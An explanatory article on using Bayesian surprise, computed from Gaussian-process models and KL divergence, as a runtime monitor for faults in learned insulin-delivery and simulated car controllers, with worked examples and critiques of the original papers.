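# Bayesian surprise as a runtime monitor for faults in learned closed-loop controllers

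## Background: feedback controllers, monitors and Gaussian processes

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour looks wrong. It can base this alarm on Bayesian surprise. At every time step, the monitor predicts how the controlled system is about to change, once using a model of correct operation and once using a model of the system's recent behaviour. Bayesian surprise measures how far apart these two predictions are. It should stay low and fairly steady in normal operation and rise when some part of the system changes.

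Luis Avila and Ernesto Martínez, of the research institute INGAR in Santa Fe, Argentina, developed the method between 2012 and 2015, mostly on a simulated artificial pancreas. *Continuous Performance Monitoring of a Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System using Bayesian Surprise* (Ávila and Martínez, 2012) presents a simpler, early version, which describes glucose readings by a normal distribution and measures how much new readings shift it. *Behavior monitoring under uncertainty using Bayesian surprise and optimal action selection* (Avila and Martínez, 2014), the main account of the monitor, replaces that distribution with Gaussian processes, a regression method that attaches a variance to every prediction. *Agent Behavior Monitoring using Optimal Action Selection and Twin Gaussian Processes*, a short conference paper from the same year, applies the idea to a simulated car on a hill. *An active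 inference approach to on-line agent monitoring in safety-critical systems* (Martinez and Avila, 2015) adds a step in which the monitor simulates the controller's upcoming actions.

### The artificial pancreas as a feedback loop

The hormone insulin moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. People with type 1 diabetes no longer make it, and an artificial pancreas is a set of devices that doses it for them. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm (sometimes on a phone) calculates how much insulin to give, a pump infuses that amount, and the patient's body responds. The cycle then repeats, every six minutes in the 2014 simulations.

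A closed-loop controller measures a system, chooses an action and measures again, so its actions affect its later inputs. The measured condition of the system is called the state, and the rule that turns a state into an action is called the policy. In Avila and Martínez, the state consists of the latest glucose reading and the previous step's insulin rate, and the action is a change in the insulin rate.

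Delays make the loop hard to control. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, which lags blood glucose by up to about five minutes under good conditions. Insulin is slower. Rapid-acting insulin delivered under the skin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). A controller that reacts to each high reading without allowing for earlier doses that have yet to take full effect will give too much insulin, and a pump that carries only insulin cannot counteract the excess.

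The 2014 journal paper treats 3 to 10 millimoles of glucose per litre of blood (mmol/L) as the normal range. The 2012 paper uses a narrower range, 3.9 to 7.8 mmol/L, so "out of range" means something different in each. Both sets of limits have counterparts in current practice. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that counted readings below 3.0 mmol/L as hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose). The narrower range matches the "tight range" of 70 to 140 mg/dL in a new roadmap for automated insulin delivery, which *Diabetes Dialogue* (Isaacs, 2026) summarises.

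Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which over years contributes to heart disease, stroke and damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A severe shortage can bring on ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, much sooner. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, which can lead to brain damage, coma and death. An alarm that comes an hour late may therefore be no use against an overdose, even if it still helps with slow deterioration.

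The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards make automated insulin delivery the preferred way to deliver insulin in both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, according to HCPLive (2026). Most commercial systems are hybrids, which adjust the dose automatically but rely on the user to announce meals. In January 2026 Lal and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet cleared any commercial system for use without these announcements, and Isaacs described the same dependence in October. Controllers that contain neural networks have reached phase 3 trials. In an earlier pilot trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues review, a neural-network controller kept glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established algorithm that plans doses with a mathematical model.

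### Where a fault can arise

A fault can start in the sensor, the controller, the actuator (here the pump) or the controlled system (here the patient's body). The remedy depends on where the fault started, even when the glucose curve looks much the same.

Sensors drift out of calibration. The body also covers an implanted sensor with fibrous tissue, which makes its readings lag further behind blood glucose. The controller may then be computing sensible doses from wrong readings.

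The usual problem in the controller itself is poor tuning. If the algorithm responds too strongly to a high reading, it can push glucose below the safe limit. If the dose cap is too low, glucose stays high after meals. A controller on a phone also depends on a wireless link to the sensor and pump, and interference can delay or corrupt the data.

According to Avila and Martínez, the most common mechanical failure of an insulin pump is a blocked catheter. The patient gets less insulin than the controller commanded, so glucose rises. The blockage can also give way suddenly and release the built-up insulin at once, causing an overdose.

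A fault can occur in the controlled system without any device being broken. A patient may become more or less sensitive to insulin, or glucose may start to fluctuate more than it did when the policy was learned. The unchanged policy then no longer suits the patient. In hybrid systems the patient is also an operator, and *A hybrid automata approach for monitoring the patient in the loop* treats the announcement of meals and exercise as a human contribution that needs its own fault monitoring. The simulated controllers of Avila and Martínez work from glucose readings and past insulin, so a meal shows up in their inputs only as a rise in glucose.

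Feedback makes these causes hard to distinguish. If the catheter is partly blocked, glucose climbs, the controller orders more insulin, and glucose still falls too slowly. A patient who has become less sensitive to insulin would produce nearly the same record of readings and orders. A monitor that uses only this record can detect that the loop has changed, but it will often need other evidence to locate the change.

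### Why a learned policy is hard to check in advance

Some controllers are easy to interpret. A PID controller, the standard simple design in industry, adds three terms to a basal insulin rate: one for the present error, one for the accumulated error and one for how fast glucose is changing. An engineer can predict much of the controller's response from the three constants that weight these terms.

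A learned policy is much harder to inspect. It is a function that an algorithm has fitted to many simulated or recorded interactions, and nobody can check its output in every case because glucose and insulin rates vary continuously. Testing a sample of states is only a limited check, because the policy's actions determine which states come next. A slightly wrong dose can lead to a state that was rare in training, where the policy's output is an extrapolation.

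The simulated patient also differs from the real one. De Paula, Acosta and Martínez (2014) call the dynamic complexity of glucose–insulin metabolism the main obstacle to widespread use of an artificial pancreas. Most models of that metabolism describe an average patient, and even in one person the same meal and the same exercise can give different glucose curves on successive days. Avila and Martínez imitate this variation by adding random fluctuations to a deterministic model. A single run, good or bad, is then weak evidence about whether the controller is working correctly. Their specification (the statement of how the controlled system should behave) is therefore a probability model, learned from simulation and used to judge whether the observed changes are probable under correct operation.

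Al-Dhaleai and colleagues still list safety validation and transparency among the major barriers for learning-based insulin controllers. Even with better validation, these controllers would still need a monitor, because a test before use checks the sensor, pump and patient as they are on that day, and several of the faults above develop later.

### Gaussian-process regression on state changes

The monitor needs a model that predicts the next change in the state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A rise of 0.5 mmol/L in six minutes may be alarming where the model is accurate to within 0.1 mmol/L, but unremarkable where it is accurate only to within 1 mmol/L.

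Each past step supplies one training example. If the system was in state $x_k$, the controller took action $u_k$ and the next state was $x_{k+1}$, then the input and the target are

$$z_k=(x_k,u_k),\qquad \Delta x_k=x_{k+1}-x_k .$$

When the state has several components, each has its own model. The conference paper differs in using states without actions as inputs. The change is a convenient target because the regression starts from an expected value of zero and returns to it wherever it has no data. The default prediction is then that glucose stays where it is, which is tolerable, whereas predicting the glucose level directly would give an absurd default of zero.

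A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In regression these variables are the values of the unknown function at different inputs. What remains to specify is how strongly any two values go together, and a covariance function, or kernel, does this. Avila and Martínez use

$$k(z_i,z_j)=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2\right)+\lambda\,\delta_{ij}.$$

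The first term is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it decreases as the inputs move apart. The second term adds a noise variance $\lambda$ when an observation is paired with itself ($\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise).

Now take $n$ past changes, stacked in a vector $y$, and a new input $z_*$ whose change $y_*$ is still unknown. Under the model all $n+1$ numbers are jointly Gaussian:

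$$\begin{pmatrix} y\\ y_*\end{pmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K & k_*\\ k_*^{\top} & 1+\lambda\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values among the training examples, noise included, and $k_*$ is the vector of kernel values between those examples and the new input. Conditioning on the known part $y$, by the standard rule for Gaussian distributions, gives a Gaussian prediction for $y_*$ with mean and variance

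$$m(z_*)=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(z_*)=1+\lambda-k_*^{\top}K^{-1}k_* .$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the changes seen before, usually with most of the weight on similar situations. The variance is $1+\lambda$ with no data and shrinks as relevant examples accumulate. It includes the added $\lambda$ because the monitor compares predictions with noisy measurements; the variance of the underlying function alone would omit this term.

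We can work through a case with two training examples by hand. The numbers are invented, and the state is glucose alone to keep the input short. Let $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

| Example | Glucose (mmol/L) | Change in insulin rate (mU/min) | Observed change in glucose (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| B | 9 | 1 | −0.2 |

The squared distance between A and B is $1^2+1^2=2$, so their kernel value is $e^{-1}\approx0.368$, and

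$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.368\\0.368&1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

What should happen at a glucose level of 8.5 with the insulin rate unchanged? The squared distance from this new input is 0.25 to A and 1.25 to B, which gives $k_*\approx(0.882,\,0.535)$. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ yields weights of about 0.785 for A and 0.244 for B. The predicted change is

$$0.785\times0.4+0.244\times(-0.2)\approx0.27\ \text{mmol/L},$$

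and the variance is

$$1.01-(0.882\times0.785+0.535\times0.244)\approx0.19,$$

a standard deviation of about 0.43. At a glucose level of 4, far from both examples, the kernel values almost vanish. The prediction there is a change of about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is what the model gave before it had any data.

The observed changes $y$ appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. If glucose starts to fluctuate widely in familiar conditions, the predicted variance will not increase until $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are refitted.

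The monitor keeps two such models. The reference model predicts state changes for a loop that behaves as specified, and the observed model learns from the running loop's recent data. For the artificial pancreas, the observed model holds 30 examples, or three hours of readings, so $K$ is a 30-by-30 matrix that a small computer can invert between readings.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Each model gives a whole distribution, so subtracting one mean from the other would throw away half the information. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares complete distributions. For probability densities $P$ and $Q$ it is

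$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,dx .$$

The integral is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that $P$ gives an outcome and the probability that $Q$ gives it. If the outcomes are discrete, a sum replaces the integral. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes very large if $P$ often produces an outcome that is nearly impossible under $Q$.

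Suppose $P$ gives a 90% chance that the next glucose reading is in range and $Q$ gives 50%. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37 .$$

In the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 0.51. This quantity is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions, although Avila and Martínez often call it one. The general definition of surprise in their 2014 journal paper puts the beliefs held before the data first, while their conference paper puts the beliefs held afterwards first. Surprise values computed in opposite orders are not on the same scale, so an alarm threshold chosen for one order cannot be used unchanged for the other.

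## What counts as surprise

Researchers have defined surprise mathematically in many ways, and the two best-known definitions can give different results even for a routine glucose reading. Shannon surprise measures how improbable an observation was, while Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes the observer's beliefs. Avila and Martínez call their monitor's measure Bayesian surprise, but it differs slightly from the original definition, and the difference matters when a fault lasts for hours.

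### Improbable readings and changed beliefs

The Shannon surprise of an observation $y$ is

$$S_{\text{Shannon}}(y)=-\log P(y).$$

It is zero if the observation was certain, and it grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver argued that a rare event need not be surprising, and Avila and Martínez apply his point to glucose. Suppose a sensor reports in steps of 0.1 mmol/L, and 90% of readings fall in the normal range, spread evenly over the 70 values from 3.0 to 9.9. Each of these values has a probability of about 1.3% and a Shannon surprise of 4.35 nats. A reading of 6.4 is therefore improbable, but someone who expected a normal reading learns almost nothing from it. Shannon surprise also depends on the sensor's resolution. With steps of 0.01 mmol/L, the surprise of every reading would rise by 2.3 nats, even though nothing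 about the patient had changed.

Weaver's remedy was a surprise index, which divides the average probability of an outcome, $\sum p_i^2$, by the probability of the outcome that occurred. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, computes this average for Poisson-distributed counts. For the glucose sensor, suppose another 5% of readings fall evenly across the 30 values below 3.0, and the last 5% across the 150 values from 10.0 to 24.9. The index is then about 0.9 for any normal reading and 35 for any high one, at either resolution.

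Another remedy is to group the outcomes. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) gives a lottery example from Günther Palm. The draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is exactly as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, but it is more surprising because so few draws have such a simple description. If readings are similarly grouped by range, "in the normal range" has a Shannon surprise of 0.11 nats and "above the normal range" has 3.0. Shannon surprise can work well once someone has decided which differences between readings matter.

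Bayesian surprise leaves that decision to the observer's hypotheses. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed it mainly to explain what attracts visual attention. Their observer starts with a prior distribution $P(M)$ over models of the world, receives data $D$, and uses Bayes' theorem to obtain a posterior distribution $P(M\mid D)$. Surprise is the divergence between the two:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}}(D)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(M)\,\|\,P(M\mid D)\big).$$

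Avila and Martínez illustrate this with three hypotheses about a patient's glucose, which may be running low, normal or high. The version below uses invented numbers. Each row gives the prior probability of a hypothesis and the readings expected if it is true.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Reading below 3 | Reading from 3 to 10 | Reading above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.94% | 98% | 1.06% |
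| High | 0.05 | 2% | 18% | 80% |

To update the beliefs, multiply each prior by the entry for the reading that arrived, then rescale the three results so that they add up to 1. A normal reading gives a posterior of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The surprise is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.01}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.98}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.01}\approx0.08\ \text{nats}.$$

A high reading gives 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, and

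$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.01}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.19}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.80}\approx1.34\ \text{nats}.$$

The high reading is about 16 times as surprising. The sensor's resolution no longer matters, because every reading within a range has the same effect on the beliefs.

With the posterior first, the two values would be about 0.05 and 1.9. The order matters more when data rule out a hypothesis completely. Surprise is then infinite with the prior first, even if the hypothesis was already very improbable, but stays finite with the posterior first.

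The posterior-first order also shows exactly how the two kinds of surprise fit together. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, a 2025 paper on curiosity and inquiry, splits Shannon surprise into two terms:

$$-\log P(D)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(M\mid D)\,\|\,P(M)\big)+\mathbb E_{P(M\mid D)}\big[-\log P(D\mid M)\big].$$

The first term is Bayesian surprise, and the second is the improbability that remains after the observer has updated its beliefs. For the normal reading above, Bayesian surprise accounts for only 0.05 of the 4.35 nats. The standard example of the difference, which Barto and colleagues repeat, is a television screen showing random "snow". Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its Shannon surprise stays very high, but Bayesian surprise disappears once the viewer has learned to expect random frames.

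### Other definitions of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from neuroscience and psychology, which are versions of ten basic measures. It groups the definitions by how much of the observer's belief is needed to calculate them. A prediction error requires only the observation and a single predicted value. Shannon surprise requires the probability of the observation, and Bayesian surprise requires the whole distribution over hypotheses.

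Some of these measures are interchangeable in practice. For example, if predictions are Gaussian with constant variance, Shannon surprise increases with squared prediction error, so both rank observations in the same order. Bayesian surprise does not always rank observations in the same order as Shannon surprise.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also classify the definitions by whether they quantify the failure of a prediction, evidence that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for the observer's confidence, or the information gained. Bayesian surprise measures information gain, as does postdictive surprise, which Kolossa and colleagues introduced in 2015. Postdictive surprise is the KL divergence between the observer's predictions of the next observation before and after the update. Shifting belief between two hypotheses that predict the same readings does not affect it, even if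 the hypotheses differ in other ways.

Bayes-factor surprise measures evidence of change. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, define it as

$$S_{\text{BF}}(y)=\frac{P(y;\pi^{(0)})}{P(y;\pi^{(t)})},$$

where $\pi^{(0)}$ is the belief the observer held before any data and $\pi^{(t)}$ is the current belief. A value above 1 means that the observation fits the original, uninformed belief better than the current one. Their example is a friend who walks to a café every day and suddenly starts to arrive earlier because a new bridge has opened. The old arrival times are now misleading, and it is better to start again than to average them with the new ones.

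The glucose example shows how differently these measures behave. The table compares the patient's first reading with one taken after 240 normal readings, a day's worth at six-minute intervals. The comparison assumes that readings are independent and that the patient's true condition never changes.

| Measure | First reading, normal | First reading, high | After a normal day, normal | After a normal day, high |
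|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon (nats) | 4.35 | 8.01 | 4.27 | 9.56 |
| Bayesian (nats) | 0.08 | 1.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Postdictive (nats) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bayes-factor (ratio) | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 4.7 |

Bayes-factor surprise is 1 for any first reading because the observer's current belief is still its original one. After a normal day, the observer is so sure of the "normal" hypothesis that one high reading barely changes its beliefs. Bayesian and postdictive surprise therefore stay low, while Shannon and Bayes-factor surprise rise.

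### Whether the monitor measures Bayesian surprise

Avila and Martínez regard the original definition, which integrates over all possible models, as too conceptual to compute. They use the monitor's two Gaussian processes instead. The reference model represents the prior belief that the policy is good and that the sensor and pump work, and the observed model replaces the posterior.

They defend the name on two grounds. First, new data change the parameters of the observed model, which they describe as a kind of Bayesian updating. Second, they say the general theory requires only that the prior and posterior have the same functional form. Two Gaussian processes meet this condition.

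The argument about functional form is weak. The glucose readings of two unrelated patients may both follow normal distributions, but neither distribution is the posterior of the other. A posterior comes from applying Bayes' theorem to a particular prior and some data. The monitor fits its observed model separately, starting from the Gaussian process's default prediction of no change, rather than by updating the reference model. The observed model does update as data arrive, but the monitor never compares that model before an update with the same model after it.

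A less serious objection is that the monitor compares predictions of state changes, whereas Itti and Baldi compare beliefs about models. Postdictive surprise also compares predictions, and a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it represents a belief about how the system works. However, the monitor matches postdictive surprise only loosely, because postdictive surprise uses the same input for both predictions. The monitor starts both from the same state, but it gives the reference model the action that the reference policy would choose and the observed model the action of the running controller. Part of the divergence can therefore come from the difference between the two actions.

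The monitor's measure is structurally closer to confidence-corrected surprise, another entry in the taxonomy, which compares an observer's current belief with the belief a newcomer would form from the latest observation alone. The monitor likewise compares an established model with one based only on recent data, but it uses up to 30 observations and never revises the established model. "Divergence from the specification" would be a more accurate name than "Bayesian surprise".

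For a monitor, the departure from the original definition is mostly an advantage. Suppose a catheter stays partly blocked all night. Bayesian surprise would rise while the observer learned the new behaviour, then fall back towards zero once it had learned to expect that behaviour. The divergence from a fixed reference can stay high for as long as the fault lasts. It can also reveal a fault present from the first reading, which an observer that learned only from the running loop might learn as normal.

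### Surprise that fades as data accumulate

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, object that Bayesian surprise becomes "stubborn" because the more data an observer has, the less any new observation can change its beliefs. Their example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. Under standard Bayesian updating, one such observation would hardly have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small.

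In the glucose example, after ten normal readings, it takes five high ones in a row before "high" becomes the most probable hypothesis. After a full day of normal readings, it takes 95, which is nine and a half hours of high glucose.

Much of this stubbornness comes from the assumption that the patient's condition never changes. Liakoni and colleagues drop that assumption and allow a probability $p_c$ of a sudden change at every step. The correct update is then a weighted average of two beliefs, one that adds the new observation to everything learned so far and one that starts again from the original prior. The weight on starting again is

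$$\gamma=\frac{mS_{\text{BF}}}{1+mS_{\text{BF}}},\qquad m=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

With a 1% chance of change at each step, two high readings are enough to make "high" the most probable hypothesis, no matter how many normal readings came before them.

Wang and colleagues propose a different solution. Mutual information measures how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. Their mutual information surprise is the change in its estimated value when $m$ new observations join the $n$ earlier ones:

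$$\mathrm{MIS}=\hat I_{n+m}-\hat I_n .$$

They derive an upper and a lower limit for this change, so their test can react when it is too small or too large. A value below the lower limit suggests that learning has stalled or that the process has become noisier. A value above the upper limit can mean that noise has fallen or that the system has found new behaviour.

The 2026 journal version of *Mutual Information Surprise* compares the measures on a simple rule in which the output is the remainder after dividing the input by 10. The system first receives 100 examples. In one test, it then observes the same input and output another 100 times. Mutual information surprise falls below its lower limit, correctly showing that the system is learning nothing. Bayesian surprise also falls, but it has no lower threshold to trigger a warning. In another test, random digits replace the correct outputs.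 Mutual information surprise again crosses its lower limit, while the single-step Shannon and Bayesian scores fluctuate erratically.

These results do not transfer directly to Avila and Martínez's monitor. The tests computed Bayesian surprise in its postdictive form from Gaussian-process predictions, but they compared successive versions of a single learning model, with no fixed reference. Mutual information surprise also serves a different purpose, testing whether a system is still learning about its environment. Mutual information does not change if every output shifts by the same amount. If a patient's glucose began to rise by an extra 0.3 mmol/L at every step, from the same states and doses, the mutual information would stay the same even though the patient could be in danger.

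The monitor avoids stubbornness in two ways. Its reference model does not learn from the running loop, so a long run of normal data cannot make it more confident and a slow fault cannot gradually become part of it. Its observed model is small enough for new data to matter. A simpler problem gives an idea of the effect of size. Suppose that an observer estimates the average of some readings with known noise, starting with no prior information. After $n$ readings, a new one that lies $e$ standard deviations from the current estimate has a Bayesian surprise of about

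$$\frac{e^2}{2(n+1)}\ \text{nats}.$$

A reading four standard deviations from the mean scores 0.26 nats of surprise after 30 readings but only 0.001 after a month of readings. A Gaussian process would produce different numbers because it gives more weight to similar examples, but limiting it to 30 examples also keeps old data from overwhelming new data.

The protection is incomplete because the monitor does not always keep the latest 30 readings. In the version with a selection step, it adds an example only if the stored ones cannot approximate it closely enough. When the store is full, the monitor chooses which example to replace based on age and redundancy. Some examples can therefore remain for more than three hours, and a small fault that produces data similar to the stored examples may enter the observed model slowly or not at all.

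A fixed reference model cannot adapt to a harmless change. If a patient's insulin needs shift permanently and a clinician retunes the controller to match, surprise may stay high even though the loop works well again, and it will not fall until someone fits a new reference model.

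## The specification: a learned model of correct behaviour

Avila and Martínez define correct behaviour as optimal behaviour. They assign a penalty to every state, search in simulation for the policy with the lowest total penalty, and record how the state changes under that policy. The probability distribution of these changes is the specification. Correctness therefore depends on whether the optimal policy would probably have produced the next change in state, not on a single reading, such as a glucose level of 9 mmol/L.

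### Optimal transitions and performance loss

A controller cannot simply choose the cheapest action at each step, because insulin given now may lower glucose too far an hour later. Optimal control handles this with the cost-to-go $V(x)$, the total cost to expect from state $x$ onwards if every action is optimal. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(x)=\min_u\big\{\ell(x,u)+\alpha\,\mathbb E[V(x')]\big\}.$$

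Here $\ell(x,u)$ is the immediate cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$, $x'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\alpha$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later costs.

The immediate cost comes from the work of Emanuel Todorov at the University of Washington. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, lets the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly. Without a price on that freedom, the best choice would always be a certain jump to the cheapest state. The cost therefore includes a penalty for departing from the passive dynamics $p_0$, which describe how the system moves when the controller does nothing:

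$$\ell=q(x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(g(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The function $q(x)$ measures how undesirable the state $x$ is, and $g$ is the distribution the controller chooses. The controller cannot choose transitions that are impossible under $p_0$.

From this cost Avila and Martínez draw the claim that justifies their monitor. If $p^*$ is the optimal distribution of next states and $g$ the actual one, they write, the difference in immediate cost is approximately the divergence between them:

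$$\ell_g-\ell_{p^*}\approx\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p^*).$$

This cannot be right for immediate costs alone, as a coin toss from Todorov's paper shows. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0. The controller can bias a fair coin, with a control cost equal to the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. The best choice is a 27% chance of heads, which has a control cost of 0.11 and an expected outcome cost of 0.27, or 0.38 in total. Leaving the coin fair has no control cost and an expected outcome cost of 0.50. This lowers the control cost by 0.11 but raises the total cost by 0.12, which is exactly the KL divergence of the fair coin from the best one.

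The claim becomes exact once the later costs are included. With no discounting, the cost of choosing $g$ now and acting optimally afterwards is

$$q(x)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_0)+\mathbb E_g[V(x')].$$

The last two terms combine into the average, under $g$, of $\log\big(g/(p_0e^{-V})\big)$. This is almost a KL divergence, except that the probabilities $p_0e^{-V}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $G(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

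$$p^*(x'\mid x)=\frac{p_0(x'\mid x)\,e^{-V(x')}}{G(x)},$$

and turns the whole cost into

$$q(x)-\log G(x)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the controller, and it is zero only when $g=p^*$. So $p^*$ is the optimum, and any other choice increases the loss by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p^*)$. For a controller that is wrong at every step, the total increase is the expected sum of these divergences along the path it follows.

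That is a much better foundation for a monitor than the approximate version, but it covers only bad choices of action. Avila and Martínez say that the two distributions differ because the two policies choose different actions. The derivation does not cover a blocked catheter or a less stable patient, which change what an action does. The divergence still reflects such a change, but it no longer equals the harm. If a patient's random fluctuations halved while the average changes stayed the same, control would improve, yet the divergence from the old Gaussian prediction would be about 0.32 nats.

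### Policy iteration with Gaussian processes

The 2014 journal paper finds its optimal policy with GPRL, an algorithm that combines Gaussian processes with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trying actions and observing their costs. Avila and Martínez build on earlier algorithms by De Paula and Martínez and by Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Peters. GPRL works as follows:

1. Simulate some trajectories with random actions, and fit a Gaussian process to the state changes.
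2. Use this model to predict where each action in a fixed, finite set would lead. Add the most useful of these predicted states to a growing collection of support states, balancing unexplored regions against ones that already look good. Then update the model.
3. At every support state, compute the cost of each action as its immediate cost plus the discounted cost-to-go of the predicted next state. Keep the cheapest action, and fit further Gaussian processes to the costs.
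4. Fit another Gaussian process to the cheapest actions. Its mean is a policy that gives an action for any state, including states between the support states.
5. Start again with the improved policy, and stop when successive policies settle down.

In the last step, GPRL computes the average KL divergence between successive policies over the support states. It stops when the relative fall in this average from one round to the next is below a tolerance. As printed, the rule would also stop the search if successive policies kept differing by the same large amount, or by more each time. The rule tests whether improvement has ended, which doesn't prove that the policy is optimal, and the paper describes the resulting behaviour as near-optimal.

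The algorithm returns both the policy and the reference model of state changes. For the artificial pancreas, Avila and Martínez trained the policy on a simulated patient with a variability parameter of σ = 0.10 and an insulin sensitivity of 0.5. They took the underlying model of type 1 diabetes from Lehmann and Deutsch (1992). The simulated day contains six meals of 16 to 63 grams of carbohydrate each, for a total of 251 grams. The reference condition also includes a sensor with a 2% calibration error and a five-minute lag, so ordinary sensor error is part of correct behaviour. In 125 simulated runs with more variability than in training, the policy kept glucose within the normal range.

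The Bellman equation assumes that the state contains everything from the past that affects the future, but this state contains only the glucose reading and the previous insulin rate. It omits food in the gut and insulin that is still taking effect. In the simulator, glucose passes from the gut into the blood at a rate of 1 per hour, so half of it is still in the gut after 42 minutes. A patient who has just eaten 63 grams of carbohydrate and one who last ate four hours ago can have the same glucose reading and insulin rate. If the policy also chooses the same action for both, the reference model must make the same prediction, although the first patient's glucose is about to climb.

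### Linearly solvable decision processes

The 2014 conference paper obtains its optimal policy by a more direct route. A Markov decision process is a control problem in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Normally the minimum in the Bellman equation makes it nonlinear, and an algorithm has to search over actions repeatedly. With Todorov's cost, the optimal choice is already known from the formula for $p^*$, so the equation reduces to $V(x)=q(x)-\log G(x)$. Now define the desirability of a state as

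$$z(x)=e^{-V(x)},$$

which is large where the remaining cost is small. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

$$z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p_0(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

The equation no longer contains a minimum, and each desirability is a weighted sum of others. A computer can solve this system of linear equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each optimal transition probability is then the passive probability times the desirability of the destination, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the coin, heads has a desirability of $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ and tails has a desirability of 1. Multiplying both by one half and rescaling gives 27% and 73%, as before.

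The exponential trick does not give a linear equation in $z$ when the discount factor is below 1, as in the general formulation of the journal paper. In continuous problems, control can shift the distribution of next states but cannot change its shape, and Todorov requires the random noise to enter the system where the control does. A car satisfies this requirement if gusts of wind and the engine both act as forces. The simulated pancreas does not, as it stands, because its noise acts directly on glucose while the controller acts on insulin.

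Avila and Martinez built their car specification from Todorov's test problem. A car sits in a valley and has to park on the slope at horizontal position 2.5, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up from the start. Its state consists of its position and velocity. Gravity is 9.8, the damping coefficient is 0.5, and costs for time and engine force accumulate until the car reaches the goal. In the conference paper, the car reaches the goal when it is within 0.2 of the target at a speed below 0.5, which is more lenient than Todorov's limits of 0.05 and 0.2.

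To turn this into linear equations, they divided positions from −3 to 3 and velocities from −9 to 9 into a grid of 101 by 101 states. The passive dynamics give the probabilities of moving between grid points in a time step of $h=0.05$, with nine possible values of the noise. Solving for $z$ gives the cost-to-go, and its slope in the velocity direction gives the optimal force:

$$u^*=-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_2},$$

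where $x_2$ is velocity. A Gaussian process for the state changes under this policy then serves as the reference model, in the same form as the observed model. Todorov found the linear method more than ten times faster than policy iteration on his version of the problem.

One parameter, $\sigma$, sets both the noise and the price of force. For a force $u$, the KL penalty in each time step is

$$\frac{h\,u^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

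Avila and Martinez used $\sigma=0.1$, which gives a force of 1 a cost of 2.5 per step. In Todorov's simulation, which has ten times the noise, the same force has a cost of 0.025. Reducing the simulated noise therefore also makes the optimal driver use much less force, unless the other costs change in proportion. The grid is also so coarse that the discrete model can represent the random part of the motion only roughly. By the paper's equations, the nine noise values span about 0.13 units of velocity, less than the 0.18 between neighbouring grid points.

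### Desired states as expected states

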